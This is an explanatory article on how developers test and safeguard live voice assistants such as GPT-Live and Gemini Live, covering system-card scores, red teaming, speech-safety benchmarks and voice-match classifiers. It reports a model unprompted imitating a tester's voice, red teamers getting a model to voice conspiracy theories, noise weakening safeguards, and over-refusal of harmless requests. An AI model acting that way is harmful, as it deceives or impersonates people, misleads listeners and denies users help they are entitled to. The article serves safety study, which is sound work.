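# How developers document and mitigate risks in real-time voice and video assistants

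## How live assistants work and where safeguards can act

A live voice assistant is a program that holds a spoken conversation with a person, usually through a phone, and replies within a second or two. Some also take in images from the phone's camera or a shared screen. These assistants developed from text chatbots, and developers first designed most of their safeguards, including filters, trained refusals and account rules, for typed conversations. All of these safeguards are harder to apply to speech because it carries more information than text and leaves less time to check it.

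The main consumer products in late 2026 are OpenAI's ChatGPT Voice and Google's Gemini Live. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). That count includes people who only dictate text, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for conversations. ChatGPT Voice now runs on GPT-Live-1 by default for paying subscribers and on the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini for free users. Gemini Live runs on Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, which also powers features in Gmail and the note-taking app Keep, according to Li's *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* (2026). Companies that build their own voice products have more models to choose from, including xAI's Grok Voice 3.0, Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime and Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic, which are listed on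 the *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

### Three designs

Suppose a woman holding a box of tablets asks a live assistant, in an unsteady voice, "Is it all right to take the rest of these?" A child is crying in the next room. The words alone could come from anyone finishing a course of antibiotics, but her tone could mean she is considering an overdose. How much the assistant receives beyond her words depends on its design.

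The oldest design is the cascaded pipeline, in which a speech recognizer transcribes the question, a text model writes a reply, and a speech synthesizer reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on speech models, notes that emotion, speaking rate and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) cannot influence the text model, because only text passes from one program to the next. The woman's unsteadiness, her accent and the crying child are all lost at the first step. The pipeline is also slow because each program waits for the one before it. But it has one safety advantage, which is that a filter can check the reply as text before anyone hears it.

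A turn-based speech-to-speech model replaces the chain with a single model that takes in and produces audio. The best-known example is ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), which ran on GPT-4o from 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes one neural network that processes text, images and sound, so the tremor in the voice, the accent and the crying all reach the model. The conversation still proceeds in turns. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that the large model could start only after a tiny separate model, the turn detector, detected that the user had finished. If the detector fires too early, the assistant cuts the user off, and if it fires too late, the assistant seems sluggish. Because the detector relies on silence, a woman who hesitates after "take the rest" may get an answer to half a question.

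A model may also receive the sound of a voice without using it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared models that accept audio directly with pipelines built from the speech recognizer Whisper and a text model, in some cases the same text model that sits inside the audio model. On sorting news stories by topic, the audio model Ultravox and its matching pipeline agreed almost perfectly (0.93 on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 1), and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Such agreement might be expected on a task where the words are enough. On recognizing emotion in 2,610 lines of dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, however, the three open-weight audio models scored between 30% and 44%, while the strongest pipeline reached 51.8% from the transcript alone. Gemini 2.0 Flash only matched that pipeline on emotion, at 51.9%, though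 it was better at spotting sarcasm, by 68.1% to 60.0%. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Gemini lost about 10 percentage points on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, while the pipeline lost under 3. These models are old by now and answered in text, so the numbers may not carry over to GPT-Live or Gemini 3.8, but they are a reason not to assume that a model which receives an unsteady voice will act on it.

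GPT-Live uses a full-duplex design, in which the model listens and speaks at the same time, with no turn detector in the audio path. In *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue*, a survey of such systems, Chen and Yu (2025) describe the mechanism as repeated prediction. The system divides time into short steps, often of 100 to 200 milliseconds. At step t, the model draws its next slice of output aₜ from the distribution P(aₜ | e₁…eₜ₋₁, a₁…aₜ₋₁), where the e's are everything it has heard so far and the a's are its own earlier output. A slice may be part of a word or silence, so the model can handle turn-taking without a separate rule by predicting when to stay quiet. In the kitchen, a full-duplex assistant can murmur "mhmm" while the woman hesitates, wait for the end of her sentence, and stop its answer if she starts to cry.

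Because the model listens continuously, it also has to work out which sounds are meant for it. Agora's *OpenAI Didn't Publish GPT-Live's Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) tested three generations of ChatGPT's voice feature on one phone, playing recorded speech through an artificial mouth. When there was background speech while the assistant was talking, the old pipeline stopped in all 30 trials and Advanced Voice Mode (AVM) stopped in 20, but GPT-Live kept talking every time. GPT-Live also made an error the older modes didn't, answering background voices in 4 of 30 ten-second windows when nobody was addressing the assistant. Agora sells networking for voice applications and ran the test in a single day, so the rates are rough.

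### Response time

People in conversation leave a gap of roughly 200 milliseconds between turns. Developers have a commercial reason to approach that speed, because Artificial Analysis (2026) found that users generally prefer voice models that make their first sound sooner. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could respond to audio in as little as 232 milliseconds and took 320 on average. Outsiders later measured much longer delays.

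| System | Delay before first sound | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 0.32 s on average | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o Realtime, December 2024 version | 1.49 s | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-Live-1 | 1.24 to 1.34 s, depending on the model behind it | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1.18 s | Artificial Analysis |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 s | Artificial Analysis |
| ChatGPT's original pipeline | about 5 s | Agora, on a phone |
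| Advanced Voice Mode | about 1.3 s | Agora, on a phone |
| GPT-Live-1 | about 1.1 s | Agora, on a phone |

Response times from different tests are not directly comparable, so they do not show that assistants have become slower since 2024. Artificial Analysis times models on spoken reasoning questions, and a version of GPT-4o took 1.49 seconds on that test. Agora's figures include delays from the phone and the network. In Agora's comparison, GPT-Live's median is only about 0.2 seconds shorter than AVM's, and the larger improvement is in consistency. The slowest tenth of replies took more than 2.3 seconds with AVM and more than about 1.2 seconds with GPT-Live.

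### Delegation and video

GPT-Live often opens with something like "let me check that" while another model works on the answer, an arrangement OpenAI calls delegation. If the woman asks whether her tablets mix with a second medicine, the voice model can hand the question to a stronger model and keep talking to her. According to Uberti and Malkani, the server opens a session with the stronger model when a call begins and loads the conversation so far, which saves time later. A delegated request then travels on a separate path from the audio, so a slow web search delays the result but not the speech. When the result arrives, the voice model works it into what it is saying.

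At launch, the stronger model was GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) says developers can now pair GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra or another company's model. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* describes a similar offering, Extended Thinking, as a model that works through hard problems while narrating its progress. One voice may therefore deliver the work of two models, and delegated answers reflect the safety training of the model that wrote them.

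Google's live models receive video as a series of still pictures. In Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams*, the instructions for developers who use these models, an app takes a picture from the camera, shrinks it to at most 768 by 768 pixels, compresses it as a JPEG, sends it, and waits one second before taking the next. If the woman waves the box past the camera between two pictures, its label never reaches the model, whereas her voice arrives as 16,000 samples a second. Gemini Live offers both camera and screen sharing, according to the article *One model talks another one thinks*. GPT-Live had neither at launch, so ChatGPT users who wanted them had to go back to an older voice mode.

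### Why speech is harder to control than text

A listener hears spoken output while the model is still producing it. A chat app can briefly hold back a typed answer or delete it from the screen, but speech can't be withdrawn once someone has heard it. Full-duplex models make intervention harder still because there is never a finished reply to inspect. The way audio is delivered also limits what a late intervention can do. In Google's developer interface, the server sends audio in chunks, which the app queues for playback. When the user interrupts, the server signals the app to empty the queue. A late safety check could at best do the same, cutting off only the audio that has not yet played. Chen and Yu conclude that very low latency brings its own safety risks, which call for real-time filtering.

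A user's voice may also reveal who they are or where they grew up, regardless of what they talk about. A model that can generate speech can, in principle, imitate another person's voice. Text models can copy a person's style, but they have no comparable ability. During testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI recorded a case in which the model exclaimed "No!" and then, without being asked to imitate anyone, continued in a voice resembling the tester's.

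A typed conversation contains only what the user typed or pasted in, but a microphone also picks up a crying child, a visitor or a colleague at the next desk, and a camera adds their faces. None of these people opened the app or accepted its terms. Agora's four stray replies show that they can become part of the conversation as well as the recording.

### Five places for a safeguard

Developers can intervene in the training data, post-training, user input, model output, and the session or account as a whole.

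The first safeguards act on the training data. OpenAI filters it to reduce personal information and uses classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) to limit harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors. In the GPT-4o card, the company wrote that filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context. The kitchen question is an example, because removing everything about medicines would ruin the assistant for people with ordinary questions about theirs.

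Post-training is the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from most of its data. Developers can use it to teach a model to ask which tablets the woman has and how she is feeling, or to decline certain requests outright. OpenAI post-trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voice. Behavior learned this way adds no delay during the call, but it isn't guaranteed, and people can sometimes persuade a model to abandon it. Developers therefore add checks that run outside the model.

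Input checks examine what the user has said. For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its existing moderation classifier on a transcript of the user's speech. A model's safeguards can therefore be designed for an earlier generation of models. GPT-4o received vocal cues such as a tremor, but a classifier that reads transcripts receives only the words, as the text model in a cascaded pipeline does. GPT-Live has a related mismatch in timing. Parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still require separate turns, so the server has to divide continuous speech into turns.

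Output checks examine the assistant's reply. With GPT-4o, one classifier checked a transcript of the model's speech for harmful content, another compared its voice with the preset one, and either could block the audio. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes gentler options beyond blocking, such as steering the model toward a different response, playing a spoken safety message or showing sources of support on the screen.

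The last place safeguards can act is the session or the account. OpenAI can end a GPT-Live conversation in higher-risk cases and take action against accounts that repeatedly break its rules, and parents can decide whether a teenager may use ChatGPT Voice at all. Some session limits exist for other reasons. Firebase's *Limits and specs*, documentation for Google's app-building platform, lists caps on developers' sessions of 15 minutes with audio alone and 2 minutes with video among its technical specifications. These caps may shorten a harmful conversation unintentionally.

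### System cards, model cards and red teaming

Most of what outsiders know about these safeguards comes from the developers' own documents. In a system card, a developer publicly describes what an AI system does, how it tested the system, which risks it found and what it did about them. OpenAI publishes system cards that cover both the model and the filters around it. Google's equivalent is the model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* defines as a simple, structured overview of how a model "was designed and evaluated". One card covers the two Gemini 3.8 Live models and two of Google's text-to-speech models. Google last updated it on 24 September 2026.

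Both kinds of document may draw on red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Red teamers testing a voice model might disguise their voices, talk over its answers or ask it to imitate a celebrity. Red teaming is good at finding problems nobody had listed in advance but doesn't measure well how common they are, so OpenAI turned what GPT-4o's red teamers found into repeatable, scored tests.

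## How developers test a speaking model for safety

OpenAI adapted many of GPT-4o's scored safety tests from text tests. It already had written prompts for its chatbots and software for grading the answers, and it could reuse both by having a computer read the prompts aloud. For GPT-Live, two years later, it also used requests from real users.

### Text prompts read aloud

The GPT-4o system card describes how OpenAI tests the safety of the model's spoken answers. A text-to-speech system called Voice Engine turns a written prompt, such as a request for help with a crime, into a recording. GPT-4o receives the recording and answers in speech. A classifier then grades a transcript of the answer by the same rules OpenAI uses for typed answers. The tests assess only the words, except for a few in which the sound itself matters, such as those for voice imitation.

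The two main scores are "not unsafe", the share of answers without unsafe content, and "not over-refuse", the share of harmless requests the model didn't refuse. Developers need both, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect "not unsafe" score.

| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Not unsafe | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Not over-refuse | 0.89 | 0.91 |

In the more serious categories, the model scored as well in audio as in text, or slightly better. The widest gap was on nonviolent crime, where it scored 0.97 in text and 1.0 in audio. On sexual content involving minors, it scored 0.98 in both. OpenAI concluded that refusals learned in text carry over well to speech, and these figures support that conclusion for clearly spoken requests.

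These figures appear in the web version of the card and in the appendix of the PDF, but a table in the PDF's main text has lower ones: 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio on "not unsafe", and 0.81 for text and 0.82 for audio on "not over-refuse". OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy, which leaves some doubt about the figures. Text and audio scores are close in both sets, but the share of unsafe spoken answers is 7% in the main-text table and about zero in the other set, which is a large difference in measured safety.

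OpenAI also lists several weaknesses of the method, including that TTS can garble a prompt. In OpenAI's examples, an algebra question full of symbols makes little sense when read aloud, while a question about how much light a telescope gathers works well. If GPT-4o fails on a garbled prompt, the fault may lie with the TTS system, so OpenAI skipped or rewrote such prompts.

A more serious weakness is that synthetic speech may not resemble the audio users send. OpenAI says its recordings may not capture intonation, emotional tone, background noise or cross-talk (other people speaking at the same time). In the kitchen example, Voice Engine would probably read "Is it all right to take the rest of these?" in an even voice, with no child crying in the background. The model could pass the test with a routine answer about antibiotics, even though the same answer might be dangerous for the woman who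 asked.

The third weakness is that graders read transcripts, which leave out sound effects, background noise and any change in the assistant's voice. Transcripts also leave out delivery, so a grader who reads "you'll be fine" can't tell whether the assistant said it warmly or dismissively.

OpenAI tested whether the model behaves differently depending on the speaker's voice. It used Voice Engine to produce spoken prompts in three of ChatGPT's voices and in voices based on 27 samples from English speakers of different genders and from many countries. OpenAI found no difference in the model's safety behavior between voices, and only a marginal, statistically insignificant drop in ability with the more diverse set. This is decent evidence that an accent in English doesn't weaken the safeguards, but the test didn't cover other languages or vary the speaker's emotion.

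### GPT-4o's red teaming

Human testers can supply some of what synthetic prompts lack, because they speak in their own voices and can try a different approach when an attempt fails. OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases from early March through late June 2024.

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Input | Output | Conversations |
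|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | With early safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges and longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | With improved safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates for release | Audio, video | Audio | Longer conversations in real time |

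The four phases had 170 places in total, so some testers probably took part more than once. Testers used an internal tool in the first three phases and talked to the model through Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app, as customers would, only in the fourth. That order makes sense for development, but it gave testers the least time to find problems specific to live conversation before release.

The testers' fields ranged from child safety and biometrics to steganography, the craft of hiding messages. They looked for illegal erotic content, self-harm, fraud, impersonation, misinformation and many other problems. They got the model to repeat false claims aloud and to make up conspiracy theories, and they worried that a listener might find these more persuasive than a reader would. They also saw what OpenAI calls anecdotal evidence that noise and interruptions weakened the safeguards. OpenAI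 sometimes used their material to generate training data as well as tests. It didn't publish how many attempts the testers made or how often they succeeded.

Two outside organizations, METR and Apollo Research, also assessed GPT-4o after OpenAI had released it with text output only. They examined whether the model could act autonomously or scheme against its overseers. The red teamers therefore did most of the independent testing of its speech.

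### GPT-Live's two test sets

OpenAI built two new sets of "voice-native" tests for GPT-Live. The first, the production set, uses voice conversations from people who agreed to share them to improve OpenAI's models. Before using a recording, OpenAI checks that the user's permission still holds and removes personal information. It then compares the answers of the two GPT-Live models with those of the AVM models they replaced.

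| Production prompts | AVM | AVM mini | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The largest gain was on illicit behavior, where GPT-Live-1's failures fell from 26% of answers to 3%. It did worse than its predecessor only on emotional reliance, and the mini model did worse only on sexual content.

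For the second, synthetic set, OpenAI generates prompts from its safety policies, targeting difficult cases and situations too rare to collect from users, and then converts them into speech. OpenAI used the same method for GPT-4o, but here the prompts are written for the purpose.

| Synthetic prompts | AVM | AVM mini | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
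| Illicit behavior | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Self-harm | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Sexual content | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Hate | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Personal data | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In these tests, both GPT-Live models beat their predecessors in every category, often by a wide margin. OpenAI warns that such results may not carry over to real conversations, which tend to be longer and more ambiguous, and in which some users keep pressing the model. On mental health, for example, GPT-Live-1 improved by 27 points on synthetic prompts but did not improve on real ones.

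OpenAI doesn't define the scores, but it evaluates each response for safety, so 0.97 most likely means that 97% of responses passed. The newsletter article *One model talks another one thinks* instead reports the scores as the share of queries that the model "flagged", which would be a different skill. An assistant could respond safely to the woman with the tablets by asking how she is feeling, without flagging anything, or it could flag her question as risky and still suggest a dangerous dose.

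### What the scores can and can't support

OpenAI built the production set around cases in which the AVM models "were not yet giving ideal responses", which favors the new model. Suppose two equally safe models each answer 100 of 1,000 prompts badly, but both models answer only 30 of the same prompts badly. The old model would score 0 and the new one 0.70 on a test built from the old model's 100 failures. The scores would be reversed on a test built from the new model's failures.

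OpenAI's set is much less extreme than this, since the AVM models still answered most of its prompts safely. But it is biased in the same direction, and nobody outside the company can work out by how much. The synthetic set should be less biased, because OpenAI wrote those prompts from its policies and chose areas where it expected its existing models to be weak. GPT-Live's lead is larger on that set, so it is probably safer than AVM on the kinds of request tested, though how much safer is unclear.

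A test made of prompts selected for AVM's failures will also tend to miss mistakes that only GPT-Live makes, such as its replies to background voices in Agora's trials, and any harm those mistakes cause.

The scores also don't measure how often problems occur in real use, as OpenAI points out. A score of 0.90 on mental health doesn't mean that one in ten such conversations ends badly, because most real conversations are easier than the test. In its card for the text model GPT-5.1, OpenAI distinguishes between offline tests, which approximate a worst case and often use very long conversations, and online measurements, which track how common a problem is among users. It reported early results of both for that model. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for a later text model, has one section on challenging prompts and another on representative ones. The GPT-Live card covers only challenging prompts.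 OpenAI writes that it can also measure how common problems are in GPT-Live through monitoring, but it gives no rates.

OpenAI also doesn't give the number of prompts, but it says that the mini model's drop on sexual content, from 0.97 to 0.95, isn't statistically significant. In a standard comparison of two proportions, a gap of that size becomes significant at about 740 prompts per model, so the set was probably smaller, although rounding makes the estimate loose. For the gain on illicit behavior, from 0.74 to 0.97, even 50 prompts would be enough to rule out chance, and selection is the bigger worry.

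The GPT-Live card has no score for over-refusal, which OpenAI had measured for GPT-4o, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better judgment and how much from greater caution. A model that gave a crisis hotline number at every mention of tablets might do well on the self-harm test but fail to help someone with a question about antibiotics.

OpenAI tested GPT-Live with delegation switched on, as customers use it, so some answers may have been safe because of the stronger model in the background. This setup is right for judging ChatGPT as it stood in July 2026. It is less useful to a company that now pairs GPT-Live-1 with a different model, because OpenAI doesn't report how many test answers involved delegation or how the voice model scored alone.

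OpenAI considered the most severe risks for the voice models without delegation. Its Safety Advisory Group decided that neither model could plausibly reach the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement, the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks. OpenAI didn't run the self-improvement tests, on the grounds that both models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This seems reasonable for the voice models by themselves, but for delegated work the relevant tests are those of the model that does the work.

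### Whether the model heard the users

GPT-Live may have received transcripts instead of audio in the production set, which is meant to show how the model handles real speech. After describing the privacy checks, OpenAI writes, "We then transcribe the audio, generate the model's response", and adds that it evaluates that response. Taken literally, this means that GPT-Live received a transcript of what the user said. For the synthetic set, OpenAI says explicitly that it used the recordings as audio inputs.

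The literal reading fits the order of the steps, and it is plausible because a voice can identify a person even after their name has been deleted. But the card doesn't rule out that OpenAI made the transcripts for the privacy review or for the graders, and still played the recordings to the model.

If the literal reading is right, GPT-Live receives only the words in this test, as the text model in a cascaded pipeline does. It would miss any slurring that might suggest the woman has already taken too many tablets, and it couldn't tell a child's request from an adult's unless the wording made the difference clear. The transcripts also omit timing, so the test can't show whether GPT-Live talks over someone in distress or mistakes a pause for the end of a sentence. Real transcripts are still useful for testing how safely the model responds to what voice users say, because people phrase things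 in ways that no policy writer would invent and return to a refused request from a new angle.

This also affects how to compare the two tables. AVM scored 0.90 on mental health with production prompts and 0.57 with synthetic ones. The synthetic prompts may be harder, and OpenAI says the two sets test different kinds of risk. But if one set was given as text and the other as audio, part of the gap could come from AVM handling spoken prompts less safely than written ones. OpenAI could check this by running the synthetic prompts as both text and audio, as it did with its text tests for GPT-4o.

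### GPT-Live's red teaming

Internal and external red teamers also tested GPT-Live, working in several languages and without the filters and interventions that surround the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI ran a baseline round before any safety training and two more rounds as it improved the safeguards. Comparing the rounds should show what the training achieved. Removing the outer safeguards also makes the test stricter, because filters can't hide the model's weaknesses.

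The testers covered impersonation, speaker identification, sensitive traits, self-harm, emotional reliance, scams and manipulation, and audio distortions. They also covered "child-coded voice", though OpenAI doesn't explain whether the user or the assistant sounds like a child. The baseline round led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI also found in that round that the model already followed policy on voice cloning and impersonation.

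OpenAI writes that the later rounds "validated" its safeguards as robust, but gives no figures to support this. The card doesn't state how many people took part, how many hours they spent, which languages they used or how often they got past the model's training, either at the baseline or at the end. Even one success rate from each stage would let a reader judge the claim. The GPT-4o card also lacks success rates, but it gives the size of each phase and what the testers had access to.

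The GPT-4o red teamers tested the complete app in their final phase. OpenAI describes no such phase for GPT-Live, so no published red-team results cover the spoken warnings and forced endings that ChatGPT now relies on in risky conversations.

OpenAI publishes a wider range of safety tests for its recent text models than for GPT-Live. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update from OpenAI, covers attacks spread over several turns, mental health conversations with simulated hostile users, and performance in cases that real users flagged. People normally talk to a voice assistant over several turns, so these tests would suit GPT-Live at least as well. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card for a newer voice model, GPT-Live-1.1, and the July scores don't automatically apply to that model.

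### Independent benchmarks

Researchers outside the companies have built speech-safety tests that address several of these gaps. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) is the closest in design to OpenAI's GPT-4o tests. It uses 1,400 unsafe prompts, 100 in each of 14 categories that include self-harm, terrorism and financial crime, and presents each prompt as both text and speech. It also scores the difference in safety between the two versions, called cross-modal safety inconsistency.

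It improves on OpenAI's method in two ways. Before grading an answer for safety, the researchers check that the model understood the prompt, which addresses the problem of garbled speech. Without that check, a model that misheard a request for bomb instructions and talked about bath bombs would look safe. They also replace the pass or fail of OpenAI's "not unsafe" score with four grades: refusal, harmless response, risk-conditioned response and harmful response. This distinguishes refusing a request from answering it harmlessly. But to isolate the effect of the words, the researchers use the same neutral voice, a woman's with an American accent, for every prompt. Like OpenAI's method, theirs therefore doesn't test whether a speaker's tone affects the safety of the answers.

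*VoxSafeBench* (2026) examines that blind spot by testing whether models take account of who is speaking, how they speak and where they are, as well as what they say. Billa's experiments suggested that some models fail to detect such cues. *VoxSafeBench* found that models can also detect a child's voice, slurred speech or a bystander and still answer as if they hadn't. A developer who only tests whether a model can label emotions or ages would miss this second failure, because the model could correctly label the woman's voice as distressed and then tell her to finish the packet.

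*Safety for Whom?* (2026) applies a similar comparison to assistants that watch first-person video. Each model receives the same video twice, once with the user's question in text and once in synthesized speech, so any difference in the result comes from the form of the question. The grading distinguishes refusal, awareness of the danger, an unsafe answer and failures unrelated to safety. It also considers whether the danger threatens the user or someone else, which matters for an assistant that can see bystanders. In a separate analysis, the researchers varied the speaker's apparent age and sex for one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. This goes further than OpenAI's accent test because a child's voice may call for a different answer, whereas an accent shouldn't. However, the models reply in text, so the benchmark doesn't test what they would say aloud.

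*AOR-Bench* (2026) measures over-refusal, which OpenAI stopped reporting. It tests whether audio models reject requests that sound harmful but aren't, even when the context makes the innocent meaning clear. It also tests whether the speaker's emotion, gender or speaking rate affects the decision. Tests that use only transcripts or a neutral synthetic voice would not reveal whether a model refuses harmless questions more often when the speaker sounds angry or talks fast.

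Training models to respond to the voice can cause over-refusal. *ParaBridge* (2026) describes a method that teaches speech models to act on three cues, with 1,000 recorded queries for each: a child speaking, a child being present, and the speaker's emotion. The trained model sometimes overreacts, refusing harmless requests or commenting unprompted on the speaker's feelings. The researchers reduced these false alarms but didn't eliminate them, and they warn that the same ability could be used to profile people by sensitive traits. A developer that trains its assistant to notice the woman's unsteady voice would therefore need to test it on people who have a cold, are tired or are nervous on the phone.

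## Keeping the assistant to approved voices and marking its speech

Even when an assistant's words are acceptable, it can speak in the voice of someone who never agreed to it. OpenAI calls this unauthorized voice generation. A fraudster can cause it deliberately by giving a model a clip of somebody's grandson and asking for a plea for money in his voice. A model can also start to imitate the person it is talking to by accident. Developers try to prevent both by confining the assistant to a few preset voices. Some also put an inaudible mark in its speech so that people can later tell where a recording came from.

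### How a model copies a voice

A speech model doesn't need separate training for each voice it can produce. It turns sound into tokens, which are codes from a fixed list, and predicts which tokens come next. Moshi, a full-duplex model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, uses eight tokens for each frame of sound and 12.5 frames a second, according to *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026), a paper on watermarks. Each token is one of 2,048 possibilities. Fifteen seconds of speech is therefore 1,500 tokens, which record the speaker's pitch, accent and rhythm as well as the words. In real recordings, a person who is speaking usually keeps speaking, so a model trained on enough audio learns that a sample will most likely continue in the same voice. This lets anyone who chooses the sample control which voice the model produces.

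In March 2024, OpenAI said that Voice Engine, the system that reads test prompts aloud, could use text and a single 15-second recording to produce speech that closely resembled the speaker. Partners in its limited preview had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI proposed that any wider release include a check that speakers were knowingly adding their own voices and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to create. It also urged banks to stop verifying customers by voice.

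These rules control who may upload a voice sample, but they are little help in a conversation, where users supply a sample simply by talking. In OpenAI's training examples for GPT-4o, the system message (hidden instructions at the start of a conversation) contains a recording of the preset voice, and the model learns to speak like that recording. Once the user starts talking, the model could also imitate the user's voice, but it should imitate only the preset one.

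In the "No!" recording from GPT-4o's testing, the model imitated the user's voice instead of the approved one. OpenAI describes such cases as rare and links some of them to short, often inaudible messages, which users produce when they cough or talk in noisy places, such as a car. It also says that spoken conversations have more turns than typed ones, and that those turns are more often cut off or malformed. OpenAI reports only a correlation, but one plausible explanation is that an almost empty turn gives the model little evidence that the user has finished, so it continues the user's part. The kitchen in the earlier example, with a crying child and a woman whose voice is failing, has the kind of noise and broken speech that OpenAI describes.

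### Preset voices and the voice-match classifier

OpenAI's first safeguard is post-training. Every ideal answer in GPT-4o's post-training audio uses the preset voice, so the model learns to keep to that voice whatever other voices it hears. This makes imitation less likely, but OpenAI still lists accidental voice generation as a weakness of the trained model.

The second safeguard is a separate classifier that runs while the model is speaking. It compares the output with the preset voice the user has chosen. If they don't match, the system blocks the audio and ends the conversation. OpenAI doesn't explain how the comparison works, but the usual method is to have a neural network convert each stretch of speech into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding. The network learns to give recordings of the same person similar embeddings. For two embeddings u and v, the standard measure of similarity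 is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A system of this kind raises an alarm when the similarity falls below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more impostor voices but also stops more normal speech. Longer samples give more reliable embeddings, but the listener hears more of the wrong voice while the classifier collects the audio. OpenAI doesn't publish the detection delay, so outsiders can't tell whether a user would hear one word of an imitation or a whole sentence.

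An OpenAI spokesman told TechCrunch that the company had added a "system-level mitigation" for the imitation problem. OpenAI's own account supports the conclusion that the model could still imitate a user but the system would hang up when it did. Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model emulates the user’s voice in a noisy background* relayed the spokesman's remark and went further, concluding that the model no longer had the problem.

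### What the classifier's scores mean

OpenAI reports that the classifier catches 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice in its internal tests. The test material included other preset voices, clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt, and assorted recordings of people. Recall was 1.0 in both English and other languages. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, which means 4% and 5% of the classifier's alarms, respectively, were false.

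Estimating how often the classifier would interrupt a normal conversation requires knowing how many of the test clips contained a wrong voice, which OpenAI doesn't report. If, for example, there were 1,000 English clips and half contained a wrong voice, a classifier with perfect recall would raise 500 correct alarms. For those to make up 96% of all alarms, there would have to be about 21 false ones, so the classifier would wrongly stop about 21 of the 500 normal clips, or roughly 4%.

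If the model used a wrong voice in 1 of every 10,000 real conversations, and the classifier wrongly stopped normal conversations at the same 4% rate, it would catch the one real case and cut off about 417 normal conversations. Precision would fall from 96% to about 0.2% with the same classifier and threshold. If only a tenth of the test clips were deviations, the same published precision would imply about 4 false alarms in 900 normal clips. At that rate, there would be about 46 false alarms in the 10,000 conversations, so nearly all alarms would still be false.

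OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem, writing that the classifier may be overcautious when the conversation isn't in English and that it disconnects more conversations than necessary. The published gap between English and other languages is only one percentage point, but the non-English figure pools about 20 of the world's most widely spoken languages, and OpenAI notes that they won't all perform equally. Red teamers' recordings had already shown that the classifier performs differently across languages. Speakers of one language could therefore be disconnected far more often than the average suggests.

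OpenAI also doesn't say how many samples its perfect recall is based on. If the classifier's true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent samples is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives m ≈ 3/n, so a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3% after 100 samples, or 0.1% after 3,000. OpenAI doesn't define "meaningful" either. This matters most for a user whose natural voice is close to the preset, because an imitation of that user might not count as a deviation.

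Accepting many false alarms to avoid a few misses is reasonable if the main fear is impersonation, but harder to defend if the call drops while the woman is explaining how many tablets she has taken. A gentler response, such as replacing the flagged audio with a preset voice reading the same words, would make false alarms less harmful, but OpenAI describes only blocking and disconnection for GPT-4o.

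### The dispute over Sky

The classifier can check whether ChatGPT sounds like its approved voice, but it can't determine whether that voice was fair to use. That became a public question in May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o with a voice called Sky. Many listeners thought Sky sounded like the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*.

Johansson said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her in September 2023 to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and that she had declined. Two days before the demonstration, he asked her through her agent to reconsider. She called the resemblance "eerily similar" and pointed out that Altman had posted the single word "her" on the day of the event. Her lawyers asked OpenAI to explain how it had made the voice.

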